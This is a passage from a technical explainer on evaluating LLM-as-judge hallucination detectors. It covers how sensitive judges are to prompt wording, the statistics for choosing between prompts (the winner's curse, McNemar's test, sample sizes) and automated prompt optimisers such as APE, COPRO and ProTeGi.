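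The apparent flip rate was nearly identical for every judge. Judges differ in most respects, so the rate probably came from the test. In hallucination detection, "Is this answer supported?" and "Is this answer a hallucination?" are both natural questions, and a good answer gets YES to the first and NO to the second, so it is easy to mistake these opposite answers for a changed verdict.

The first version had other faults. Its 75 items were written into the program, although the description said they came from existing benchmarks. The right choice always came first in the paired tasks, so a judge that always answered A would get a perfect score on them. The researchers also claimed, based on only three judges from one vendor, that the task matters more than the choice of judge, but they have since dropped that claim. On coherence, the steadiest and least steady judges differ by 0.270, while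 a typical judge's results differ by 0.146 across all four tasks.

Even the rebuilt version had a fault at one stage. The program alternated between true and false statements and rotated through the pairs of templates in step, so the choice of templates gave away the correct answer. The researchers found such faults by asking what score a rule that ignored the text's meaning could get. Someone paraphrasing a detection prompt can similarly check that every version keeps the same criterion and the same labels with the same meanings, and that no version is used mostly on hallucinated or mostly on sound answers.

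### Whether the wordings are equivalent

JudgeSense's factuality templates contain only an instruction and a statement, with no source document or reference answer, so the results apply to factual correctness and may not carry over to faithfulness. The benchmark also assumes that its paired wordings are equivalent, which nobody has independently checked. If a judge treats "accurate" as slightly stricter than "factually correct", it is answering two different questions, and the benchmark counts correct answers that differ as instability. JudgeSense also includes no OpenAI models and covers only English.

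Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, address both gaps. They took established judge prompts and generated four rewordings of each. Three annotators then scored pairs of prompts on whether both required the same task, giving an average of 76 out of 100. One of the judge prompts asks for groundedness, which is close to faithfulness, and has the judge rate from 1 to 5 how well the evidence supports an answer. Another asks for correctness against a reference answer. The table gives the agreement (Fleiss's kappa) between the verdicts under the five wordings, meaning the original and its four rewordings.

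| Judge | Groundedness | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3-VL | 0.66 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| GPT-4o | 0.55 | 0.47 |

Five runs of an unchanged prompt reached a kappa of 0.89, so rewording made almost no difference to Kimi-K2.5 on groundedness but a large difference to the older GPT-4o. This is the most direct evidence here that wording matters when the judge is given a source. It also shows that a judge can be consistent on groundedness but not on correctness. The figures may overstate the effect of wording alone, because Fleiss's kappa treats a move from 4 to 5 as a full disagreement and 76 out of 100 leaves room for some real differences in meaning. Ten people working from the same reworded instructions reached 0.80, but the comparison with the judges is rough because the researchers rescaled the human figures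 to run from 0 to 1.

A study's findings depend on how strictly it defines a rewording. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) compared two templates on ten questions with two small OpenAI models, running each 20 times and taking the response that won most often. The winner changed between templates in 5 of the 20 question-model pairs. But the sample is tiny, and one template also included step-by-step instructions, so the templates differed in more than phrasing.

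A prompt's layout, like its phrasing, can change the verdicts. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *MIRAGE-Bench*, using a judge that looks for hallucinations by agents. Agents are language models that take actions, such as clicking buttons on a web page, and one kind of hallucination is clicking a button that isn't there. The judge, OpenAI's o4-mini, scored each action 0 (hallucinated), 1 (incomplete) or 2 (faithful). The researchers made two new versions of its prompt by reordering parts such as the scoring rules and the explanation of the risk, and changing the heading levels, while keeping the content the same. On 160 samples, one version gave the same score as the original prompt 87.5% of the time, and the other 77.5%.

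Zhang and colleagues concluded that the judge was largely robust. Their repeat runs allow a rough check of this. With the prompt unchanged, two runs at temperature 1 agreed with the run at temperature 0 on 84.9% and 81.9% of scores. Agreement was therefore slightly higher for one shuffled layout than for a repeat, and somewhat lower for the other. The repeats mixed two temperatures, so they are not a proper baseline, and with 160 samples a difference of a few points could easily be chance. The tests show little harm from changing the layout, but they don't rule it out.

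### Is prompt sensitivity an artefact of scoring?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the prompt sensitivity reported in earlier research came from the way researchers marked the answers. They tested seven models released in 2024 and early 2025 on six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates for each. On multiple-choice questions, a common scoring method ignores the model's reply and checks which option it gives the highest probability. On open questions, a program looks for the expected answer in a fixed format. Either method can mark a correct answer wrong when a new template leads the model to express it differently.

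The contrast was largest for Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. The standard deviation of its accuracy across the 12 templates was 0.28 with probability-based scoring and 0.005 when Gemini 2.0 Flash compared the replies with the answer key. With this change in scoring, the average correlation between rankings of the four open models under different templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92. On mathematics problems, a program that could recognise equivalent expressions did as well as an LLM judge, which supports the view that rigid matching caused the variation.

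Some sensitivity to wording still remained. People marked 600 replies per benchmark, from 50 questions with 12 templates each. All 12 replies got the same mark on 73% of the questions, but on only 52% in GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. Accuracy can stay level across templates while individual answers change, if the changes cancel out.

Bellibatlu and colleagues respond that this research compares ways of scoring a model, whereas theirs tests the scorer. Hua and colleagues reworded the questions put to the models but, apart from small adjustments for each benchmark, kept the judge's prompt the same. When they replaced the judge with GPT-4o-mini on ARC-Challenge, they got nearly the same accuracies, but comparing a reply with a multiple-choice key is one of the easiest judging tasks. A judge with a fixed prompt may well score models consistently when the questions are reworded,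 but that would leave unmeasured how much its verdicts change when its own prompt is reworded.

The objection about rigid scoring applies to a few of the JudgeSense results, because a judge can lose agreement when the program can't read its replies. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose between passages, 32.7% of its replies were unreadable under one set of templates and 12.2% under the other, so the researchers rightly don't treat its 0.158 loss of agreement there as a change of judgment. On factuality, however, 17 of the 24 usable judges produced no unreadable replies, including Magistral Small and Llama 3.1 8B, which had some of the largest losses. These judges answered YES under one wording and NO under another, and more lenient scoring would not remove that difference. Older research probably overstated how much wording affects models that answer questions, but wording still changes the verdicts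 of some models used as judges.

### A stable judge can still be wrong

A judge that passed every answer would have perfect stability and catch no hallucinations. JSS doesn't use the correct labels, so a high score doesn't show that a judge is accurate.

Rewording a prompt can also change many of a judge's verdicts without changing its accuracy. With two labels, every flip either corrects a wrong verdict or makes a right one wrong. If a rewording causes 20 flips of each kind in 200 answers, accuracy stays the same even though one verdict in five has changed. Changes that cancel out in a similar way may explain a result from Subasic and colleagues. On three datasets with public human scores, none about hallucination, the best of five wordings had a correlation with the human scores only 0.00 to 0.02 higher than the default's, although the wordings often disagreed with each other.

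Such cancelling may make a judge good enough for computing an average over thousands of answers, but it doesn't help a user whose one correct answer gets blocked, and it may not protect a ranking. When Subasic and colleagues ranked four models by the correctness of their answers to questions about short passages, positions changed in 43.3% of comparisons between wordings, and the top-ranked model also changed. In one test of dialogue quality, the ranking never changed. These rankings used only 100 answers per task, so models of similar quality could easily swap places.

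Feng and colleagues give a formula for the relation between stability and quality. Write V for the share of votes that each verdict gets in a group of calls, p̄ for its average over many such groups, and e for the correct answer. The expected squared error is then

E‖V − e‖² = E‖V − p̄‖² + ‖p̄ − e‖²

The first term on the right is the spread of the votes around the judge's average verdict, and the second is the distance of that average from the truth. Making the judge more consistent reduces the first. But if the judge flags a sound answer under nine wordings out of ten, making it perfectly consistent will probably lead it to flag that answer under all ten.

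Their temperature experiment supports this. Lowering the temperature reduced the spread of the votes for both Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-4-31B. Qwen's total error fell from 0.485 to 0.341, but Gemma's barely changed. Even for Qwen, the effect on accuracy depended on the rule for ties among four votes (two wordings, each with both orders of the answers). If the system abstained on a tie, the estimated change in accuracy was −1.9 percentage points (interval −14.4 to +10.7). If it tossed a coin, the same votes gave a change of +8.0 points (interval −0.9 to +16.8). The lower temperature had doubled the ties, from 19% to 39%, mostly because the judge tended to choose whichever answer came first. The formula carries over to hallucination detection, but the size of this result shouldn't, because a judge that checks one answer at a time has no such order effect.

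### A moved threshold or better separation

Two prompts can also differ in how they change the errors. Suppose a judge gives every answer a suspicion score and flags those above a threshold. The scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, around a mean of 0 for sound answers and 2 for hallucinated ones. A threshold of 1, halfway between the means, gives equal rates of false alarms and misses. A rewording might make the judge more suspicious, which has the same effect as lowering the threshold to 0.5. Or it might help the judge tell the two kinds of answer apart, widening the gap between the means from two standard deviations to three.

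| | Distance between means | Threshold | False alarms | Misses | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 2 | 1 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 0.92 |
| More suspicious | 2 | 0.5 | 30.9% | 6.7% | 0.92 |
| Better separation | 3 | 1.5 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 0.98 |

The more suspicious wording catches more hallucinations but raises almost twice as many false alarms, so measuring only misses would make it look better than it is. AUROC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, stays at 0.92. In this model it equals Φ(d/√2), where d is the distance between the means and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Better separation lowers misses to the same 6.7% and also reduces false alarms.

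A judge that returns only labels gives no scores to compute AUROC from, but signal detection theory, a method from the study of perception, can estimate both quantities from its error rates. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) uses the standard formulas

d′ = z(H) − z(FA) and c = −½[z(H) + z(FA)]

Here H is recall, FA is the false-alarm rate, and z converts a proportion into the matching point on a normal curve. The separation is d′, and c is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint, with lower values for a more suspicious judge. (The theory's own name for c is "criterion", which has nothing to do with the criterion in a detection prompt.)

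In the invented example from the first section, prompt A caught 75% of the hallucinations with 10% false alarms, so the formulas give a d′ of 1.96 and a c of 0.30. Prompt B caught 90% with 20% false alarms, which gives a d′ of 2.12 and a c of −0.22. Prompt B caught more hallucinations mostly because its threshold for flagging an answer was lower, by about half a standard deviation. The separation hardly changed, and with only 40 hallucinated answers the small gain could be chance.

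Research on other tasks suggests that this is common. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* applied the formulas to refusals, counting the refusal of an unsafe request as a catch and the refusal of a safe one as a false alarm. It found that system prompts affected the threshold more than d′. In *Represented but misread* (2026), prompts meant to bias a model towards one response moved the threshold in all 14 comparisons that allowed a test, but changed d′ reliably in only 3. Because those prompts were meant to shift the threshold, they are weaker evidence about paraphrases that are not. Neither study is about hallucinations.

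If paraphrases of a detection prompt work the same way, a modest shift in the threshold would explain the flips in JudgeSense. In the model above, lowering the threshold from 1 to 0.5 flips 15.0% of the verdicts on sound answers and 9.2% of those on hallucinated ones. With equal numbers of each, as in the factuality statements, 12% of all verdicts flip, which is close to the share that rewording flipped for the least stable judges. JSS can't confirm this explanation because it records only whether two verdicts differ, not which one was right.

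Even without labels, the direction of the changed verdicts can indicate whether a rewording did more than shift the judge's threshold. Lowering the threshold can only turn passes into flags. If verdicts change in both directions, and more often than they do when the same prompt is run again, the rewording has changed how the judge ranks the answers, and moving the threshold back won't undo that. Judging whether the new ranking is better or worse requires labelled answers.

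## Why comparing prompts by hand misleads

People usually choose a detection prompt by writing a few versions, running each on a small labelled sample and keeping the one that scores best. Bui, Brech and colleagues (2024), in *The Two Sides of the Coin*, did this for a competition in which a model receives a sentence and two translations or paraphrases of it, and must pick the hallucinated one. For the translations, they tried 15 prompts with Llama 3, a small open model of the time, and kept the one that did best on a trial set of ten items. They concluded that finding the best prompt was a significant challenge.

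Their models are now outdated, but part of the difficulty is arithmetic and applies to any judge. With ten items, changing one verdict moves the score by 10 percentage points.

### The best of ten equal prompts

Suppose that ten prompts all have a true accuracy of 80%, meaning that each would get 80% of an endless supply of similar items right. On a sample of 100 items, chance will push each score a little above or below 80%. The typical size of this deviation, the standard error, is

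√(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04, or 4 points.

If ten prompts are all 80% accurate and their measured scores have a standard deviation of 4 points, the top scorer is just the prompt whose score chance raised the most. The highest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. If the prompts' errors were independent, the top scorer would therefore appear to be 80 + 1.54 × 4 ≈ 86% accurate on average.

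Real prompts make many of the same errors, because they all run on the same judge and some items are hard for it under any prompt. If the correlation between their errors is ρ, the chance variation they share moves all ten scores together and doesn't affect which prompt scores highest. The remaining variation in each score has a standard deviation of 4 × √(1 − ρ). With a correlation of 0.75, this is 2 points, and the top prompt appears to be 80 + 1.54 × 2 ≈ 83% accurate.

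A correlation of ρ = 0.75 is realistic for paraphrases. When two prompts have the same accuracy p, the share of items that only one of them gets right is 2p(1 − p)(1 − ρ), which is 8% here. That is within the range for the JudgeSense judges in the previous section's table, where rewording changed between 2% and 20% of the factuality verdicts.

| Labelled items | Standard error | Best of ten, independent errors | Best of ten, correlation 0.75 |
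|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 8 points | 92.3% | 86.2% |
| 100 | 4 points | 86.2% | 83.1% |
| 400 | 2 points | 83.1% | 81.5% |
| 1,600 | 1 point | 81.5% | 80.8% |

The choice does no harm in this example, since all ten prompts are equally good. But reporting 83% or 86% as the judge's accuracy is a mistake, because the winner will be right 80% of the time on new items. Statisticians call this overestimate the winner's curse. To get an unbiased estimate, the developer has to measure the winner again on items not used to choose it.

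### How much of the winner's lead is real

Prompts usually do differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is real. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, adapt a formula from animal breeding to estimate that part. Let s be the standard deviation of the prompts' true accuracies, and e the standard deviation of the luck that is particular to each prompt. The share of the winner's lead over the average prompt that is real is then, on average,

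h² = s² / (s² + e²).

If true accuracies vary by 2 points and luck varies by 2 points, as with 100 items and a correlation of 0.75, half of the top prompt's lead is real. The highest-scoring of ten prompts will appear 4.4 points better than the average one but actually be 2.2 points better. With only 25 items, it will appear 6.9 points better but actually be 1.4 points better. A smaller sample therefore exaggerates the gain more and also leads to choosing a worse prompt.

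Hu and Tang checked the formula on small Qwen models that rewrote their own instructions for three tasks: sorting questions by type, sorting bank customers' requests, and solving maths problems. None of these tasks involved hallucination detection. The model wrote four new versions of the instruction in each round. When they picked the best of the four on 16 items and measured it again on other items, only 1% to 51% of its lead remained, depending on the model and task.

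### Tuning repeatedly on the same items

Hand tuning rarely stops after one comparison. In each round, the developer reads the judge's mistakes, edits the prompt and keeps the new version if it scores higher on the same items.

In their main experiment, Hu and Tang let a program repeat this cycle with a fixed set of selection items, and checked the results on 600 held-out items. The final instruction scored 13 to 20 points higher on the selection items than on the held-out items when there were 16 selection items, and 1 to 5 points higher when there were 256. On the banking task, the 16-item score rose by 12.5 points on average while held-out accuracy fell by 0.6 points. The model saw examples of its failures from a separate pool, so the gap came only from reusing the selection items to decide what to keep. A person who also writes rules to fix mistakes in the selection items may well do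 worse.

Small samples can overstate gains even when the starting prompt is good. The researchers gave Qwen3.5-4B, a more recent model, a competent instruction to improve. With 16 items, it appeared to gain 12.5 points on question sorting and 14.1 on banking requests, but the real changes were −2.2 and 0.0. With 256 items, the apparent gains were 5.4 and 3.3 points, and the real ones were 4.3 and 1.8. Each figure averages only four runs, but four more runs also showed a much larger overstatement with 16 items. This setup is close to everyday practice, where people refine a prompt that already works.

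### Dividing the labelled items

*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) recommends dividing the labelled items into three parts. The developer uses 10–20% of them to write prompts and read errors, 40–60% to compare a fixed list of candidates, and 20–30% to test the chosen prompt once. The first two parts make up the development set, and the third is the test set. Nobody should edit the candidates after seeing how they compare, because that would start a new round of selection.

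The *Methodological Guide* explains why cross-validation, which rotates the part of the data that is held out, helps less here. A trained model changes with the data it learns from, but a fixed prompt at temperature zero normally produces the same verdict on an item whichever part the item is in.

With 1,000 labelled items, a developer might use 150 for writing prompts, 550 for comparing them and 300 for testing. If the judge scores 80% on those 300, the 95% interval is about 4.5 points either way. Even a small test set is useful. When Hu and Tang scored the first and current instructions on 64 fresh items, the reported gain was no longer biased on average, and its typical error fell from 15.5 to 5.7 points. That error is still as large as many of the gains people hope to find.

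For hallucination detection, all the answers to one question, or all the summaries of one document, should go into the same part of the data split. Otherwise a rule the developer wrote for one answer will also help with its near-copy in the test set, and the score will be too high. Any worked examples in the prompt should come from the development set. If the developer edits the prompt because of a disappointing test result, the test items have become development items, and the next final score needs new test items.

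Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, estimate a different quantity, the expected accuracy of a whole tuning procedure on new data. Their method, SIREN, freezes a shortlist of prompts after tuning and repeatedly splits a separate pool of labelled items in two. For each split, it uses one part to weight the prompts and the other to measure accuracy, and it then averages the results. This makes fuller use of scarce labels. However, with the weights in their main experiments, prompts that score 80% and 90% count for 47.5% and 52.5% of the result, so the estimate is close to the shortlist's average accuracy. A developer who is about to use the top-scoring prompt needs to know that prompt's accuracy instead.

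### Comparing two prompts on the same items

To find out whether prompt B is better than prompt A, a developer should run both on the same items and look at those that only one of them gets right. Here is an invented result for 400 items:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 310 | 14 |
| A wrong | 26 | 50 |

Of 400 items, prompt A is right on 324 (81%) and prompt B on 336 (84%). The 360 items on which both are right or both are wrong don't help us choose between them. Of the other 40, B is right on 26 and A on 14. If the prompts were equally good, which one was right on each of these 40 items would be like the toss of a fair coin.

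McNemar's test measures how surprising the split would then be. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, describe it as the standard test for two classifiers on paired data. Its statistic is the squared difference between the two counts divided by their sum:

χ² = (26 − 14)² / (26 + 14) = 3.6

If the prompts were equally good, the test statistic would exceed 3.84 about 5% of the time. The observed value of 3.6 falls just short of this usual threshold for significance (p = 0.058), and an exact binomial test gives p = 0.081. The 3-point gain may be real, but this sample doesn't establish it.

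Pairing makes the comparison much more precise. The standard error of the difference is 1.6 points here, but it would be 2.7 if the developer had tried each prompt on a different set of 400 items.

The test gives equal weight to a new miss and a new false alarm, so it can fail to detect a wording that reduces one type of error but increases the other by a similar amount. Running the test separately on the hallucinated and non-hallucinated answers will show this, although each test then has fewer items.

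McNemar's test also assumes that the developer picked the two prompts before seeing these results. Suppose B scored highest of nine new prompts, none of which is actually better than A. Each has about a 2.5% chance of beating A significantly by luck, so the chance that at least one does can be as high as 22%. The developer should therefore choose B on the development set and test it against A on fresh items.

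Requiring a statistically significant result makes sense before announcing an improvement, but it is a poor way to decide which prompt to use. Hu and Tang tried accepting a new instruction only if it passed McNemar's test. On question sorting, this left two models 7.4 and 12.3 points less accurate than keeping whichever instruction scored higher, because the test rejected too many real improvements. If two prompts cost the same to run, the one that scored higher is the better choice, even when the difference could be due to chance.

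### How many labelled items a comparison needs

The required sample depends on the gain the developer wants to detect and on how often the two prompts differ in correctness. For each item, let D be 1 if only B is right, −1 if only A is right, and 0 otherwise. The average of D is the gain in accuracy, δ. If d is the share of items that exactly one prompt gets right, the variance of D is d − δ², or simply d when there is no gain. For an 80% chance of detecting the gain at the 5% significance level, the number of items has to be about

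n = [1.96√d + 0.84√(d − δ²)]² / δ²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. If the prompts differ in correctness on 10% of items and the gain is 3 points, then d = 0.10, δ = 0.03 and n = (0.620 + 0.265)² / 0.0009 ≈ 870. Detecting a 5-point gain takes about 310 items.

| Items that only one prompt gets right | 2-point gain | 3-point gain | 5-point gain |
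|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 980 | 430 | 150 |
| 10% | 1,960 | 870 | 310 |
| 20% | 3,920 | 1,740 | 630 |

Detecting a gain half as large takes roughly four times as many examples. A gain is easier to detect when the two prompts behave alike, because fewer offsetting changes in their answers hide it. Card and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations. They also estimated that only 46% of the accuracy improvements they collected from earlier language-processing papers came from comparisons with an 80% chance of detecting them.

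A small sample also exaggerates any small gain that reaches significance. If two prompts differ on 10 of 100 items, only a split of 9 to 1 or 10 to 0 is significant, so a significant gain will measure at least 8 points, even if the true gain is 3.

Wrong labels increase the number of items needed. If one label in twenty is wrong at random, a true 3-point gain appears as 2.7 points in the data, and detecting it takes about 1,070 items instead of 870. Rare hallucinations also make changes in the miss rate harder to detect. If one answer in five is hallucinated, 870 items include only 174 hallucinations, too few to detect a 3-point change in the miss rate if the prompts differ on 10% of those hallucinations.

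### A good prompt for one judge may not suit another

All of these measurements apply to a single judge. The best prompt for one model may not be the best for another. For example, Llama-3-8B agreed less with the human labels on some answers under the wording that helped the other judges.

Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, tested 37 models with five judge prompts. Two were short and differed only in whether the verdict or the explanation came first. One had detailed rules, one added worked examples to those rules, and one had the judge write its own answer before assessing the given one. The 534 test items covered eight tasks, mostly detecting harmful or otherwise unwanted content. In the task closest to hallucination detection, which had 68 items, the judge decided whether an answer was factually correct according to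 a reference.

After eliminating seven models that couldn't reliably follow the output format, the researchers tried the rest on about 30 items per task and chose 12 models and three prompts to test on the full sets. The models with at least 32 billion parameters did best with the longest of the three prompts, which included examples, and GPT-4o reached an F1 of 0.96 with it. Most of the smaller models, as well as GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro, did better with a simpler prompt, though Qwen2.5 14B did best with the examples. The researchers found no clear pattern in which of the two simpler prompts suited which model.

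This is reasonable evidence that the best prompt depends on the judge, but it is too weak to justify recommending a prompt for detecting hallucinations. One person labelled every item, and with 68 items the standard error of a 90% accuracy is 3.6 percentage points. F1 scores fell slightly from the first stage to the second. Selecting the best performers on a small sample would produce such a fall, though the additional items may have been harder. The models date from early 2025 or before, so the 32-billion-parameter dividing line may no longer hold.

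*Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro, 2026) is a larger study of general quality ratings, in which four open models rated texts in 27 languages from 1 to 5 using nine prompting strategies. Strategy alone accounted for 1.2% of the variance in the ratings, and the interaction between strategy and judge for another 5.6%, so a strategy's effect depended mostly on the judge. For example, translating the instructions into the language of the text raised Gemma 3's average rating by 0.83 and lowered Aya Expanse's by 0.32. On translations into and from African languages, the same strategy gave Gemma its best agreement with human ratings (a correlation of 0.455) and Aya its worst (0.219).

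Arabzadeh and Clarke (2025), in *A Human-AI Comparative Analysis of Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Relevance Judgment*, compared prompts written by people with prompts written by language models. The prompts asked a language model to judge whether a passage was relevant to a search query, not to detect hallucinations, and the researchers compared its judgments with official human labels. They gave the same guidelines to 15 people and 15 language models, and each wrote one prompt for each of three versions of the task. All the people had published research on information retrieval and had experience with language models. After excluding the people and models whose prompts were unusable, the researchers had 72 prompts, half by people and half by models.

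The table gives the average kappa for the yes-or-no version, with the approximate standard deviation across prompts and two datasets in brackets.

| Judge | Prompts written by models | Prompts written by people |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.434 (0.05) | 0.270 (0.31) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.303 (0.10) | 0.167 (0.20) |
| Mistral 7B | 0.405 (0.03) | 0.243 (0.23) |

The prompts written by people did worse on average than those written by models and varied far more, so even an expert's first attempt can be poor. Some of the spread may come from formatting, since some prompts produced wordy replies that the researchers had to clean up. The prompts written by models were not always better. When the judges rated relevance from 0 to 3, GPT-4o did equally well with both kinds of prompt, and Llama did better with those written by people (0.102 against 0.033).

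No prompt in the collection was consistently best for all three judges. However, UMBRELA, an established prompt that breaks relevance into narrower aspects, did well with every judge on the 0-to-3 scale. A prompt can therefore work well with more than one judge, but the developer has to check it on each new one. Bui and colleagues describe a team that chose prompts on open models to save money and then used them with OpenAI's models. On 100 English–French items, GPT-4 scored 90% with one prompt and 79% with another. GPT-3.5, apparently with the same two prompts, scored 74% and 76%, so a developer testing on GPT-3.5 could not have told which prompt suited GPT-4.

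### More combinations than anyone can test

A detection prompt has many more possible versions than a person can try. Suppose a developer considers four options for each of five choices: the wording of the criterion, the authority of the source, the worked examples, the answer format and the rule for doubtful cases. That makes 4⁵ = 1,024 prompts. Testing them all on 870 items would take 890,880 calls to the judge. Testing so many prompts would also make the winner's curse worse. If all 1,024 had a true accuracy of 80%, with a correlation of 0.75 between their errors, the best would appear to be between 86% and 87% accurate on 100 items.

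Changing one choice at a time reduces the work to 16 prompts, the original plus three alternatives for each choice. This finds the best combination only if an option that helps in one prompt also helps in the others. The structured layout that Valjakka and colleagues tested lowered GPT-5-mini's agreement with the human labels under one criterion and slightly raised it under the other. A developer who began with the short faithfulness prompt and tried the layout first would have rejected it, although in this case the loss would have been small.

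### When writing prompts by hand is enough

Writing prompts by hand costs little and needs no special software. A colleague can read the prompt and check which rule the judge is supposed to apply. Reading the judge's mistakes can reveal problems that aren't visible in a score, such as a wrong label or a case that the criterion doesn't cover. Comparing few candidates also keeps the winner's curse small. With two equally good prompts, 100 items and a correlation of 0.75, the winner's score is about 1 point too high on average.

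Writing prompts by hand works best when the existing prompt has a large fault, such as the wrong criterion. In the study by Valjakka and colleagues, changing the criterion raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy from 70% to 86%. By the formula above, about 100 labelled items are enough to detect a gain that large, even if a third of the verdicts change. A developer who read a few dozen false alarms would probably have noticed even sooner that the judge was rejecting true additions.

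Once the criterion is right, the remaining differences between wordings may be only a few points. Finding them takes hundreds of labelled items and more candidate prompts than most people will write. A program can generate and score the candidates, but choosing the top scorer introduces the same selection bias, so a test set is just as necessary.

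## How automated optimisers write and test new prompts

A prompt optimiser automates the hand-tuning cycle. A language model, called the proposer, writes new versions of the detection prompt. The judge runs them on labelled items, and a program keeps the versions whose verdicts best match the labels. The main methods differ in what information the proposer receives and in how they divide a limited number of judge calls among the candidate prompts.

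### The objective

Let x be an item for the judge (an answer, with its question and any evidence), y its human label, and J(p, x) the verdict that the judge returns under the prompt p. A scoring function μ compares the verdict with the label. For accuracy, μ is 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, define the general problem of tuning a system on a budget. For a single judge whose prompt is the only thing that can change, it becomes

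p* = argmax_p E[μ(J(p, x), y)], using at most B runs of the judge.

E is the average over all the items that the judge will meet in use. Nobody can calculate that, so the optimiser works with the average over n labelled development items:

S(p) = (1/n) Σ μ(J(p, xᵢ), yᵢ)

Picking the prompt with the highest S(p) brings in the winner's curse.

Balanced accuracy fits this formula if each correct verdict counts n/(2n_h) on a hallucinated answer and n/(2n_s) on a sound one, where n_h and n_s are the numbers of hallucinated and sound answers. F1 doesn't fit, because the effect of one verdict on F1 depends on all the others. This matters for optimisers that need a separate score for each item.

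Training a neural network relies on gradients, which give the direction and size of the change in each of the network's numbers that would improve the score. The text of a prompt has no gradient because wording can't change by a tiny amount. There is no word halfway between "is" and "contains", for example. The verdict also stays the same until it jumps to the other label. With an open model, researchers can compute gradients for the vectors that represent words inside the model, but a commercial judge usually returns only its output. An optimiser working with only that output has to write candidate prompts, run them and compare their scores. *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs* (Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues, 2024) addresses this case and assumes no access to weights, gradients or word probabilities.

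### Writing instructions and ranking them

The simplest method generates many instructions and keeps the best. Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers*, call theirs Automatic Prompt Engineer, or APE. It has four steps:

1. The proposer reads a few inputs with their correct outputs and writes several instructions that could have produced them.
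2. The program scores every instruction on a small random sample of items.
3. It drops the low scorers and tests the rest on fresh items, repeating this until only a few remain.
4. It scores those few on the whole training set and returns the best.

Weak candidates therefore use few calls. In an optional step, the proposer writes variations of the survivors. This raised the average quality of the candidates, but the top instruction usually stayed the same, so Zhou and colleagues left the step out by default. On 24 simple language tasks with InstructGPT, a model from 2022, APE's instructions had a typical accuracy of 0.810, compared with 0.749 for instructions written by people.

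APE has a particular weakness in hallucination detection because the proposer has to infer the criterion from the examples. Zhou and colleagues gave it five input-output pairs per task. If none of five labelled answers contains a true detail that the reference lacks, the examples fit faithfulness and factual correctness equally well, and the proposer may write a prompt for either.

COPRO, an optimiser in DSPy, a Python library for building and tuning programs that call language models, starts from an instruction written by the user. The proposer first writes several new versions, with the number set by a parameter called breadth. After the program has scored them, the proposer gets the attempts in ascending order of score and tries to write a better one. The depth parameter sets how many times this repeats. Sarmah, Tiwari and colleagues (2024), in *A Comparative Study of DSPy Teleprompter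 Algorithms*, used a breadth of 5 and a depth of 3 for a faithfulness judge.

The COPRO proposer receives scores but not the answers that the judge got wrong, so it lacks direct evidence of why one wording did better than another. Its instructions also include the line "Don't be afraid to be creative." Creative rewording is reasonable for many tasks, but in a judge's prompt it could change the criterion, which should stay fixed.

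### Turning criticism into edits

Pryzant, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search*, give the proposer the errors. Their method, ProTeGi, repeats five steps:

1. Run the current prompt on a batch of 64 items and collect the errors.
2. Show the proposer the prompt with four of the errors, and ask for four reasons why the prompt could have failed.
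3. For each reason, ask for an edited prompt that fixes the problem.
4. Ask for two paraphrases of each edited prompt.
5. Score a sample of the candidates and carry the best four into the next round.

Here is an invented example. A judge checks answers for faithfulness to a museum's notice, which reads "Open Tuesday to Sunday from 10:00. Adult tickets cost 12 euros." The starting instruction is "Decide whether the answer contains a hallucination." The judge gets these three answers wrong:

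| Answer | Human label | Judge's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The museum is closed on Mondays. | Sound | Hallucinated |
| Two adults pay 24 euros. | Sound | Hallucinated |
| Adult tickets cost 12 euros and are available online. | Hallucinated | Sound |

The proposer might write: "The prompt doesn't explain what counts as support. The judge rejects claims that follow from the source and accepts a plausible claim that is missing from it." A second call turns this criticism into a new instruction: "Flag the answer if any claim is neither stated in the source nor directly implied by it. Restatements and simple sums count as supported, but plausible additions do not."

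The same errors could lead to a worse criticism, for example that the prompt is too lenient about unconfirmed claims. The edit might then be "Flag the answer unless the source explicitly states every claim." The program runs all three instructions on 100 development items, 40 hallucinated and 60 sound.

| Instruction | Misses | False alarms | Recall | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
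| Original | 12 | 9 | 70.0% | 72.7% | 77.5% |
| Explains support | 7 | 6 | 82.5% | 83.5% | 86.3% |
| Demands explicit statements | 3 | 24 | 92.5% | 73.3% | 76.3% |

If the optimiser scores prompts by balanced accuracy, it keeps the instruction that explains support and rejects the strict one, which requires explicit statements. If it scores them by recall, it chooses the strict instruction, despite its 24 false alarms. The strict instruction also has a higher F1 than the original. But its d′, which measures how well the judge separates hallucinated from sound answers, is only 1.69, compared with 1.56 for the original and 2.22 for the instruction that explains support. The strict edit mostly lowered the judge's threshold for flagging an answer.

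The next round starts from the 13 errors that the better instruction still makes. ProTeGi itself keeps four prompts at a time, so the original and the strict edit could also remain candidates.

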